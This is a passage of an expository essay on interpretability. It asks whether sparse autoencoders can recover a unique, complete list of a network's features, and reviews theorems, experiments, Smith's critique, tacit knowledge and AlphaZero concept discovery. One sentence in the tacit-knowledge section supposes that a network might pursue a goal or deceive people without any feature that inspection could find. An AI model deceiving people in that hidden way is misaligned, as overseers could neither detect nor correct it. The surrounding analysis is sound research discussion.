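An atom is recovered if some dictionary entry points in nearly the same direction and, with a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs. A dictionary can always keep the m most common atoms and drop the rest, which gives an error of at most some multiple of T(m). A dictionary that badly distorted a much more common atom would have a larger error, so any atoms that a low-error dictionary badly distorts must be rare.

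How many atoms this covers depends on how quickly prevalence falls. Suppose it follows a power law with exponent 2, so that the tenth atom is a hundredth as common as the first. Relative to the first atom's prevalence, the prevalences beyond the m-th then add up to roughly 1/m, and the condition becomes 1/i² ≥ C/m, or i ≤ √(m/C). The largest dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained have 131,072 entries. Ignoring the constant C, the guarantee covers about 362 atoms for a dictionary of that size, or 0.3 per cent of the number of entries. Covering 131,072 atoms would take a dictionary of about 17 billion entries. For other exponents α above 1, the number of atoms covered grows as m^(1−1/α), which gives about 50 atoms for an exponent of 1.5 and about 2,600 for an exponent of 3.

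The theorem's constant does not depend on m or M, but it does depend on K, and the proof is not designed to keep it small. The proof's formulas give a value above 10¹⁹⁰ when K is 8. With a constant that large and a long tail of rare atoms, the theorem guarantees nothing about any dictionary that anyone could build. It does establish that recovery eventually grows with dictionary size, and that nothing is lost once m reaches M and the tail is empty.

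The practical case therefore depends on experiments. Peng and colleagues simulated 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight active on each input, and report that SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. They conclude that their bound is not tight.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on 3,200 invented features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of entries and average sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a Top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, even though they accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. When the features varied in frequency by a factor of about 20,000, Top-k recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered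 features were among the most common.

Common features come first, as the recovery principle implies, but the missing features are harder to reconcile with it. These dictionaries had room for every feature, so there was no tail, and the theorem would have covered all the features if the SAEs had come close to the lowest possible error, which they evidently didn't. Crowding may also have contributed, because K × log(M/K) is about 101 in this experiment, which used 100 dimensions, but only about 50 in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, which used 512.

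A good list may exist even if training doesn't find it. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the lowest possible loss corresponds to the true features. But training can settle in a local minimum, where small adjustments no longer help even though a better solution exists. Some of these minima show feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one has taken over. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one training method, Bias Adaptation, does recover every feature under a particular statistical model of activations.

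### Parents and children

Theorem 2 requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. Many concepts break this rule. For example, an input about dogs is always also about animals. Theorem 3 covers families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If a family is prevalent enough, a large enough dictionary has a separate entry for the parent and for each child, and each entry fires on nearly the same inputs as its concept. A family qualifies if its prevalence exceeds a constant times the total prevalence of all families ranked below the (m/3)-th most prevalent, where m is the number of dictionary entries. If prevalence follows a power law with exponent 2 and the dictionary has 131,072 entries, on the order of 209 families qualify.

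This theorem guarantees which inputs the entries fire on, but not their directions. Someone could subtract some of the "animal" direction from the "dog" direction and compensate by raising the strength of "animal" whenever "dog" is active. The activation would stay the same, and both entries would still fire on the same inputs. This ambiguity is harmless when naming features by the inputs that activate them, but it matters more when trying to change the network's behaviour by adding the "dog" direction to its activations.

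Peng and colleagues also use families to explain why a broad feature can vanish from a medium-sized dictionary. Suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" have directions at right angles, and each example activates "pet" and one of the animals at strength 1. If the dictionary has only one entry, the best choice is a blend that fires on every pet and represents each one as a pet that is half cat and half dog. With two entries, the dictionary can have "pet cat" and "pet dog", and no entry fires on all pets. With three, it can have "pet", "cat" and "dog". They predict that broad features lost at medium sizes will return at larger ones, and report some cases where this happens.

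However, the two-entry dictionary in this example is already exact. It is also smaller than the three-entry one and needs only one entry per input instead of two, so the example gives no reason to treat "pet", "cat" and "dog" as the real atoms. They are the better choice only if the strength of "pet" varies independently of the strength of "cat", so that no fixed blend of the two is exact. Theorem 3 assumes this independence. Whether a network has one privileged list may thus depend less on which concepts occur together than on small variations in how strongly it represents them.

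### How realistic the assumptions are

Richness is the hardest condition to believe if we take it literally. A network with 131,072 atoms and a K of 128 would need inputs for each of about 10⁴³⁹ sets of features, and many of those sets make no sense. For example, no animal is both a dog and a bird. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes many features in its artificial data mutually exclusive for this reason. Theorem 2 is less strict, because it allows features that never occur together.

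Another difficulty is that no finite set of inputs is rich when K is 2 or more, and a language model with a maximum input length can receive only finitely many texts. Without richness, leaving near-duplicates aside, there can be a trivial rival that has one entry for every text and describes each activation with a single entry. A large and varied enough set of texts would still rule out rivals of moderate size, so richness is best treated as an idealisation.

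The sparsity assumption is also idealised. Theorem 2 assumes that every input has exactly K active atoms and that the dictionary uses the same K. A headline and a page of an encyclopaedia probably don't have the same number of features, and no one knows what K is for a real network. Peng and colleagues set K between 32 and 128, depending on the size of the dictionary. Their simulations suggest that K can be somewhat wrong, but that setting it far too low seriously harms recovery.

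Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. Their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the last two mostly cancel, so the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. True strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, so no method could distinguish the two cases from the activation alone. The example therefore violates the postulate's requirement that strengths be recoverable.

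But the SAE in that example has the right directions and gets only the strengths wrong. This is a problem for someone who wants to know which features are active on a particular input, but much less of one for someone who only wants the list. Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions are the only optimal solution when sparsity is extreme and the dictionary has exactly as many entries as there are features.

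Peng and colleagues argue that a good representation of a tennis headline should let us learn that it is about tennis. That seems right for most features on most inputs, but the postulate requires a network to keep every feature recoverable on every input, and training only rewards a network for doing well on average. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored more features by letting them occasionally collide.

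Current SAEs do not fully recover the true features even when the linear hypothesis is true by design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, with hierarchies, correlations and unequal frequencies, and tried five SAE designs, none of which was perfect. One design, which picks its latents one at a time, reconstructed activations well but learned the true features poorly. They argue that a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. The SAEs' dictionaries had only 4,096 entries, too few to list every feature, and many of those entries were inaccurate.

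None of the three theorems shows that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues point out that a sceptic could use Theorem 1 to argue against the linear hypothesis. If the hypothesis implies such a rigid list, but separately trained dictionaries disagree, then the hypothesis may be false. They respond by deriving predictions about which entries should persist across dictionary sizes and training data, and find that these mostly hold for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They have not yet tested the residual stream. Concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, raise a separate difficulty.

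*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different theory of atoms, with a corrected way of measuring the angles between directions. It too proves that sparse descriptions are unique under strong enough conditions. That proof also assumes sparsity and well-separated directions, so it is not independent evidence that networks have atoms.

### Why a network might store the world's own variables

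A better argument for atoms would explain why a network should have them. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) attempt this in *From superposition to sparse codes*, using identifiability theory, the study of when data determine the hidden variables that produced them. Suppose that a few variables, such as which objects are present and their colours, generate each image in a collection. Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a network learns to classify such images and reaches the lowest possible loss, its representation is a linear transformation of those variables, even though the relation between the variables and the pixels is highly nonlinear.

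If the variables are also sparse, sparse coding, the older family of methods from which SAEs descend, can recover them from the linear mixture, except for their order and scale. Because nobody knows the true variables, Klindt and colleagues propose checking the result by measuring how easily people can interpret it, assuming that true features are easier to understand than mixtures of them.

They illustrate the linear part with an image network. They took its activation for a picture of an elephant, added its activation for a pink ball and subtracted its activation for a plain ball. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the activation for a pink elephant, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction.

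The parts of this argument don't quite fit together, so it doesn't show that the list of atoms is a fact about the world that the network discovered. Reizinger's theorem assumes as many variables as dimensions, while superposition means having more variables than dimensions. It also assumes the variables lie on a sphere, with most of them active at once, whereas sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They add that an SAE's encoder is too simple to recover sparse codes as well as the theory allows, which might explain some of the disagreement between trained dictionaries.

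They also raise the binding problem. If a network adds up "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a blue triangle beside a red square gives the same sum as a blue square beside a red triangle. A network that can tell these scenes apart must represent something more, perhaps with separate features for blue triangles and red squares. In that case, a list of only colours and shapes would be incomplete.

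Checking features by how well people understand them would count against any real feature that no human recognises. It also could not show that an inventory is complete, because every listed feature could score well while others were missing.

### Whether different models share the same atoms

If features come from the world, networks trained on similar data should learn the same ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that two models might represent an input x as f(x) = Az(x) and f′(x) = A′z(x), with different directions, A and A′, but the same features and strengths, z. They call the shared features platonic atoms, after the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that the representations of different AI models are converging. Larger models might then be learning more of the same list of features.

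To look for shared atoms, they trained a dictionary of 131,072 entries on each of two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They then compared how strongly the entries fired on 89.2 million texts and paired each entry with at most one from the other dictionary. About 11,000 pairs, or 8 per cent of each dictionary, had activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gave about 27,000 pairs, or 21 per cent.

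The matches include entries for mechanical bearings, comments in source code and species of milkvetch. A pair for trigonometric half-angle identities has a correlation of 0.58. Both entries fire on questions about half-angle formulas, but the Gemini entry also fires on some double-angle problems where the Nemotron entry does not. With this level of agreement, it isn't obvious whether the two models share one atom or have two similar ones.

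Larger dictionaries had more matches, but the matched share generally fell. This could be because both models have the same rare atoms and SAEs recover them less reliably, or equally because the models share common concepts and differ on rare ones. Both dictionaries also learned from almost the same texts, which may explain some of the overlap. An earlier version of the paper, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, included shared features between models in the theory's predictions. The later version treats them as a further hypothesis, which seems wiser because Theorem 1 compares dictionaries for a single set of activations. Two models could therefore each have a unique list, and the lists could still differ.

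*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports higher agreement, using a single SAE with 32,768 latents for several language models. Adapters first translate each model's activations into a common space, and the SAE then picks 32 latents for each input. When two models received the same input, they shared roughly 24 of their 32 latents, or about 60 per cent of all the latents active for either model. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which played no part in training the SAE. One dictionary can evidently serve several models. But the adapters had already brought the activations into a common space, so the overlap is weaker evidence that the models would have arrived at the same atoms on their own.

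## The case that there is no single list to complete

The theorems about atomic features assume that every activation is a sum of feature directions. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave reasons to doubt this in a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Like Barez and colleagues, Smith accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis but doubts the strong one, that everything a network represents is a direction. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that a person could understand on its own, such as Arabic text.

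If both claims were true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the network, and someone could check the network's safety by going through the entries. Smith isn't sure anyone would defend the hypothesis when stated this plainly, but thinks that plans to check every feature depend on it.

A network might represent something that matches nothing in the text it reads or writes. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count of the repetitions, and a network might store such a count along a direction. A dictionary could still include this count, though nobody would work out its meaning by looking at the inputs that activate it.

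### Whether "dog" is a simple concept

Simple concepts are easier to give examples of than to define. "Dog" could be one concept or a compound of all the breeds. If "greyhound" is simple too, it isn't clear whether a network should give it a separate direction or treat it as a variation on "dog". Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts, and cites the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Sutton's evidence was that systems that learn their own structure have repeatedly outperformed systems whose designers built it in.

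Sutton's lesson counts against writing down a mind's concepts by hand. It counts less against sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions from the network's activations. We can also investigate whether a particular network has a direction for dogs, for greyhounds or for both without first deciding which concepts are simple, and a list can include both.

Peng and colleagues found that broad latents can return in larger dictionaries alongside narrow ones. Feature splitting had seemed to show that one dictionary couldn't hold both, because broad latents tended to disappear as dictionaries grew. One example involves the first letters of words. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on most words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the closest match fired on only 24 per cent of words beginning with "ab" and 34 per cent of those beginning with "ap", which now had latents of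 their own. With 131,072, a general latent fired on at least 93 per cent of both groups, and the narrower latents were still there. On average, the two largest dictionary sizes were also the best at recovering both broad and narrow categories of places and species. The researchers chose each latent on one set of examples and scored it on another, so the larger dictionaries did not score higher simply because they had more chances of a lucky match.

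The temporary loss of the "a" latent did not occur when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per input as the largest one. At least some splitting therefore comes from a setting the researcher chooses. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs learn incorrect features when this setting is wrong, and that most SAEs in use allow too few active latents.

These results answer the worry about dogs and greyhounds well, at least for embedding models, but they don't show where the list should stop. Below greyhounds there are racing greyhounds, and below those there are individual dogs. In the tests on words, places and species, the researchers chose the levels in advance, so the tests couldn't reveal whether the network has a lowest level of its own.

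### Six entries or nine

The coloured shapes example, which Leask and colleagues took from Smith, shows how a dictionary can fill up with combinations. Suppose the network has a direction of length 1 for each of the three colours and three shapes, all at right angles to one another, and every input has one colour and one shape, each at strength 1. The activation for a blue square is then the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions.

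A dictionary with those six directions reconstructs a blue square exactly with two latents at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for blue squares. SAE directions have length 1, so this latent's direction is (blue + square)/√2, and it reconstructs the blue square exactly by firing at strength √2. The penalty is then about 1.41, which is 29 per cent lower. An SAE with room for nine latents will therefore do better by learning the combinations, even though its dictionary no longer shows that blue squares and blue circles have anything in common. Smith compares this to Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who gives every number its own name and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

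Even four latents are enough if the SAE's fixed offset is the activation for a red circle: one changes red to blue, one changes red to green, and two change the shape. A red circle then needs no latents and a blue square needs two. So dictionaries of four, six and nine latents all describe this network exactly, and its activations don't determine whether it has a concept of red or just treats red as the default. The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover this case. If colour and shape varied in strength independently, the dictionaries of four and nine would no longer be exact, and there would be a much stronger case that the six latents are the real units.

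Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024) predicted that the sparsity penalty would lead SAEs to learn common combinations of features. Anders, Neo and colleagues tested this prediction in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024). Their toy network had two pairs of features in two dimensions, and each input contained one feature from each pair. When the two features in an input always had equal strength, only one of the five SAEs they illustrate found any of the intended features. When the strengths varied independently, nearly all the SAEs learned the combinations.

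Commenters objected that the data had never singled out the intended features. The network had stored each pair as two opposite directions, one pair horizontal and the other vertical. Because the features had equal strengths, every activation lay on a diagonal, which made the diagonals the natural description. The lead author agreed that the dataset's real features were not the intended ones. This supports Smith's case better than the original interpretation did, because the SAEs had not missed a true list that could have been found.

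In another version, three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, and the SAEs still didn't reliably find the intended four. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is about 0.63 for the intended directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. The intended directions had the lower penalty this time, so the failures came from the training.

Combinations of attributes also quickly become too numerous to list. Ten attributes with ten values each give 100 separate units but ten billion combinations, so a real dictionary could hold only the most common combinations. Leask and colleagues found latents that look like such combinations. They trained a second SAE on the directions in a first SAE's dictionary, and it broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that latents are often not atomic, and are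 unsure whether canonical units exist. But a network can use a direction as a whole even if the direction is made of parts. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" also fit Max Planck, so a network that distinguishes the two men must represent something more specific.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a different way to choose between dictionaries. They prefer the one that lets someone send the activations to another person in the fewest bits. Suppose two features are each present on 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, two separate latents take 0.94 bits per input, and adding a third for the combination raises this to 0.95. If they nearly always occur together, on 9 per cent of inputs, the third latent reduces the total to 0.60. By this measure, a combination should get its own latent only when it is common enough.

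This rule is sensible, but it doesn't justify choosing the six units. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that a code with L active latents out of D takes about L × (B + log₂D) bits, where B is the number of bits needed for each strength. With their value of 7 for B, a coloured shape takes 19.2 bits with six latents and 10.2 with nine. Sending the three extra directions takes more bits at the start, but with enough inputs the nine latents will need fewer bits in total. With ten billion combinations, the dictionary would account for most of the bits, and separate units would be the better choice.

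A dictionary can therefore be exact and very sparse but still wrong. This would also be true of a dictionary made of something other than single directions. None of this proves that a network has no correct list.

### An entry for every example

A dictionary that grows without limit ends up with a separate entry for every text, which makes it useless for any new input. Smith credits this point to Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who works on SAEs. After training a dictionary of 34 million latents, a team at Anthropic speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find. Gao's point means that a dictionary's size is not evidence for this, though it may still be true.

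Ayonrinde and colleagues use a formula for description length, measured in bits, to rule out a dictionary with a latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. An ordinary dictionary for the language model GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and 65 active at a time, takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation takes 5,376. They give 13,993 for the dictionary of every possible text, but this seems to come from multiplying two numbers that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary dictionary still takes the fewest bits, although the comparison favours it, since it captures only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations and the other two capture all of it.

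The size of the dictionary is a better reason to reject this extreme. If it had latents only for the billion texts in some sample, naming the right one would take about 37 bits. But the sender would first have to transmit a billion directions, each as long as an activation, and would save nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied their rule to images of handwritten digits. The sparsest dictionaries learned near-copies of whole digits, the densest learned small fragments, and the one with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

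The dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained also don't seem to approach one latent per text as they grow. The researchers compared them with k-means, which sorts activations into a chosen number of groups that get smaller as their number increases. Larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. But even the largest had only one latent for about every 690 texts, so dictionaries thousands of times larger might behave differently. Even if a dictionary could have an entry for every example, that wouldn't settle whether a correct list exists.

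### Knowledge without a representation

One reason to expect many more features is that language models can state facts for which nobody has found a latent. Smith replies that a network may know a fact, in the sense that it behaves as someone who knows it would, without any part of the network representing that fact. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A spreadsheet cell that contains a price, by contrast, represents the price explicitly.

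Some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a chess program stores the rule for how knights move. Some part of the program must apply that rule to the board. If that part had to look up a second rule for how to apply the first, it would need a third for how to apply the second, and so on. Some mechanism must therefore apply a rule correctly without looking up how.

Smith's main example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no place in the program where the reason can be found. Smith offers the example only to show that such cases are possible, and would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model. Bacteria also behave as though they were trying to spread their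 genes, without representing that goal. A network might likewise pursue a goal, or deceive people, without having a feature for the goal or the deception.

This argument has the widest reach of all Smith's arguments, because it applies whether the entries in a list are directions, curves or anything else found in activations. It allows that a list of everything the network represents could be complete, but such a list could still leave out some of the network's know-how, since tacit knowledge would not belong on it. Researchers would have to study the mechanisms in the weights to find that know-how. However, the argument about chess rules proves only that some knowledge must be tacit, and that knowledge could be as basic as how to apply a rule. Whether a network's grasp of deception is tacit has to be investigated case by case.

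### What the rest of the network does with a direction

Smith also argues, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this may vary with context. In small language models from the Pythia family, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. Many of them seemed to have a more specific role on the inputs that activated them most strongly. Someone who named them from those inputs would have missed what they did in the relative clauses. Similarly, a latent labelled "Arabic" might respond only to the alphabet or also to the grammar, and we can't tell which from the label.

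*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that researchers who break down a layer's activations without looking at the rest of the network are likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations, but that the network may use different features in its computations.

In the coloured-shapes example, two networks could have identical activations at one layer, each the sum of a colour and a shape, but read them differently at the next. The first network's next layer has six neurons that each read one colour or one shape. The second's has nine, one for each combination. Its blue-square neuron adds the readings for blue and square, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. A blue square gives 2 − 1 = 1, a blue circle gives 1 − 1 = 0, and a red circle gives −1, which becomes 0. Looking only at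 the shared activations, nobody could tell whether a network uses six units or nine. In the comments on the Apollo post, a co-author agreed that this was not a conclusive argument against studying activations.

This objection applies to any list based on activations alone, even one that the uniqueness theorem singles out. It might not apply to a list based on what later layers read. If some parts of the network read colours and others read combinations, both would belong on the list, and an entry with several uses would need a note of each. Such a list would be longer and harder to make, and its entries wouldn't have to be single directions.

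### Features without names

Even a correct entry in a list of concepts may match no human concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and argue that we need new words for what machines represent. Calling a neuron a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment, while a new word would remind them to check. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description in existing words might be enough to describe any concept, but a single word is much easier to use and to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat".

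They also reject the idea of an exhaustive map of features, which they think would not scale to large models. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without fully understanding how it works. This comparison is a fair warning that a complete list might not explain a network, but it doesn't show that no list exists. They add that there is "an infinitude of concepts" to understand about language models, rather than a finite set of features. But a finite set of features could combine into endlessly many concepts, just as a finite vocabulary can form endlessly many sentences.

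As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added an invented word to Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only the vector for that word. They trained it on pairs of Gemma's own answers, one that Gemma had scored highly and one it had scored poorly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" followed by the invented word, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2. The difference is modest, but it shows that people can refer to a model's standard for good answers before they can say what the standard is.

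Chess offers a stronger test, because AlphaZero plays better than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though it was not trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

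They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a vector, with as few non-zero entries as possible, whose dot product with the activations was higher along the preferred line. This partly answers Smith's point about search, because a direction in the network can capture part of what distinguishes the chosen line. But the layers they used have 16,384 numbers, and in a space that large some vector will often fit by chance, so the results depend heavily on how they filtered the candidate vectors.

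One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The other filter tested whether a concept was novel by checking whether patterns in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept's vector better than patterns in human games could. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

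Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the study. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

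All four improved, the first from 0 to 5 out of 12, the second from 4 to 7 out of 12, the third from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. Gains and losses this uneven imply one of at least 0.3, but even then the improvement is unlikely to be chance.

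It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. They may simply have started looking for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. In the tests on earlier versions of AlphaZero, a comparison group trained on randomly chosen positions and improved less. The grandmasters had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style.

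Schut and colleagues also had trouble putting the concepts into words. In one puzzle, White is attacking on the side of the board where Black's king stands, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and starts shifting its pieces to the other side. The researchers' closest description of the concept was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that any such label oversimplifies.

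A feature without a name can therefore still be listed, and people can sometimes learn a concept from examples when nobody can explain it in words. But we can't tell from the study how often this would work, because its filters kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and its students were among the best chess players in the world. If no human could understand a feature, someone could still record its direction and the inputs that activate it, but nobody reading the entry would know what the network was representing.

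## Whether a trained network's stock of concepts is fixed and finite

A network's concepts can't be completely listed if it keeps acquiring new ones or has infinitely many. Fodor's argument that a mind's structure limits its thoughts might seem to rule out the first problem, but he was writing about people, who each have a single brain that goes on learning. For a neural network, the argument could apply to the architecture, to everything training could turn it into, or to one trained network whose weights no longer change.

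### Architecture, training and weights

A network's architecture is the number of layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Rule and Piantadosi describe an architecture as a space of hypotheses, one for each possible setting of the weights. Training moves the network within this space but cannot enlarge it.

The limit is easiest to see in a single neuron that adds two weighted on-off inputs and fires if the total is above a threshold. Suppose we want it to fire only when exactly one input is on. Each weight must then be above the threshold, and the threshold can't be negative, because the neuron must not fire when both inputs are off. The two weights together are therefore also above the threshold, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are on. No training data can fix this, but adding a layer of neurons can.

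For a large language model, the corresponding limit is too loose to help in listing its concepts. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings. Most of these produce gibberish, and the rest include networks that handle only one of Korean and English.

Training reaches only a small part of this space, and the part it reaches depends on the data. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), a transformer pre-trained on a copying task developed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The transformer developed none when it was pre-trained on linear regression instead.

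Fodor's limits come from the system itself. A neural network has such a limit if its architecture and training method prevent it from learning a concept, whatever data it is trained on. If a language model lacks the concept of a sport because the sport was invented last month, that is only a gap in its training data, and further training could fill it. Guo and colleagues found a limit of Fodor's kind in their toy networks, which dropped features that were present in the data because the layer was too narrow. Nobody has worked out the equivalent for a large language model.

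Some evidence suggests that training leads different models to arrange concepts in similar ways. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compares how language models arrange the concepts they infer from 24 examples in a prompt. Models that got more than 70 per cent of the answers exactly right had similar arrangements, while those below 50 per cent differed more from one another. However, the better models may also have learned from much the same text.

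A trained network's stock of concepts is fixed in the sense that its weights determine which activations every possible text will produce. Nobody will ever see more than a tiny part of those activations. This is a stricter limit than Fodor claimed for people, who can go on learning all their lives, but it holds only until the weights change. After further training, any list of the network's concepts would need to be checked again.

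### Why a finite number of states settles so little

The stock is provably finite, at least if a concept has to make some difference to a layer's activations. A layer of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 65,536 bits and therefore at most 2^65,536 possible states, a number with 19,729 digits. A yes-or-no feature divides these states into those where it is present and those where it is absent, and there are only finitely many ways to do this.

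The same proof applies to people. Rule and Piantadosi mention the argument that a brain has only finitely many possible states, but nobody concludes from it that psychologists could list every human thought.

Finite machinery can also carry out unlimited computation. Some Turing-universal machines have fewer than two dozen rules, plus an endless tape on which they can write intermediate results and read them back later. A language model can use a file of notes in a similar way. Its layers still have finitely many states, but we can't tell from their number how much the model could work out with its notes.

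Counting states also leaves out what the states are about. The same state may mean that the room is hot when a thermometer is connected to the network's input, and that the pressure is high when a pressure gauge is connected instead. On a theory like Fodor's, where a concept's meaning depends on what reliably causes it, there is no obvious limit to how many meanings one state could have in different surroundings.

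### Concepts as sets of inputs

The count depends heavily on how we define a concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. This fits the practice of naming latents from the inputs that activate them. But it treats two concepts that apply to exactly the same inputs as one, a drawback Räz pointed out. It also makes the count enormous. A hundred texts can form 2^100 sets, or about 10³⁰, and most of these are arbitrary collections that nobody would call a concept.

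No dictionary could pick out every such set. In an SAE that uses ReLU, each latent fires on the inputs whose activations lie on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the activations for four inputs lie at the corners of a square. One latent can pick out any single corner or any two neighbouring corners, but not two opposite corners, because no straight line separates them from the other two. Zhang and colleagues also consider groups of latents, which pick out the inputs on which all members fire. A group of two latents can pick out the opposite corners, with one boundary on each side of the diagonal that joins them.

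If a fifth input lies in the centre of the square, however, no group of latents can pick out two opposite corners without also including the centre. In general, for a finite collection of inputs, a group of latents can pick out a set exactly when no other input lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains the set. Seven of the 32 possible sets of these five inputs fail this condition. The theorem assumes that we can place the boundaries anywhere, so it establishes which sets latents could represent, but not which ones they would represent after training.

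Zhang and colleagues also calculate how many concepts a dictionary could tell apart if each concept needs its own combination of latents. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has room for 131,072 concepts if each uses one latent, about 8.6 billion if each uses up to two, and about 375 trillion if each uses up to three. The true figures would be lower, because different combinations may pick out the same inputs or none at all. For that dictionary and a layer of 4,096 numbers, the counts under different definitions are:

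| What counts as one concept | Largest possible number |
|---|---|
| One of the layer's numbers | 4,096 |
| One latent | 131,072 |
| A combination of up to three latents | about 375 trillion |
| One state of the layer | 2^65,536 |
| Any set of states | 2^(2^65,536) |

All of these numbers are finite, but none is an estimate of how many concepts the network has. Nearly all the sets of states, for example, would be useless to the network.

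Latents often pick out different sets from the ones people have in mind. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs trained on the small language model Gemma-2-2B and looked for latents that matched the first letters of words. For each letter, they considered the latents that fired on at least 70 per cent of the right tokens and chose the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5 per cent of the chosen latents closely matched their letter. The one for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

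### How many features a layer can hold

A more informative limit comes from asking how many features the next layer could read. Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. One is that activations are sums of feature directions. The other, which they call linear accessibility, is that a single dot product is enough to read each feature's strength. Formally, every feature i has a probe vector bᵢ such that

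|bᵢ · f(x) − zᵢ(x)| < ε

for every input x with at most k active features, whose strengths zᵢ(x) lie between −1 and 1. Here f(x) is the activation and ε is the largest error we are willing to accept.

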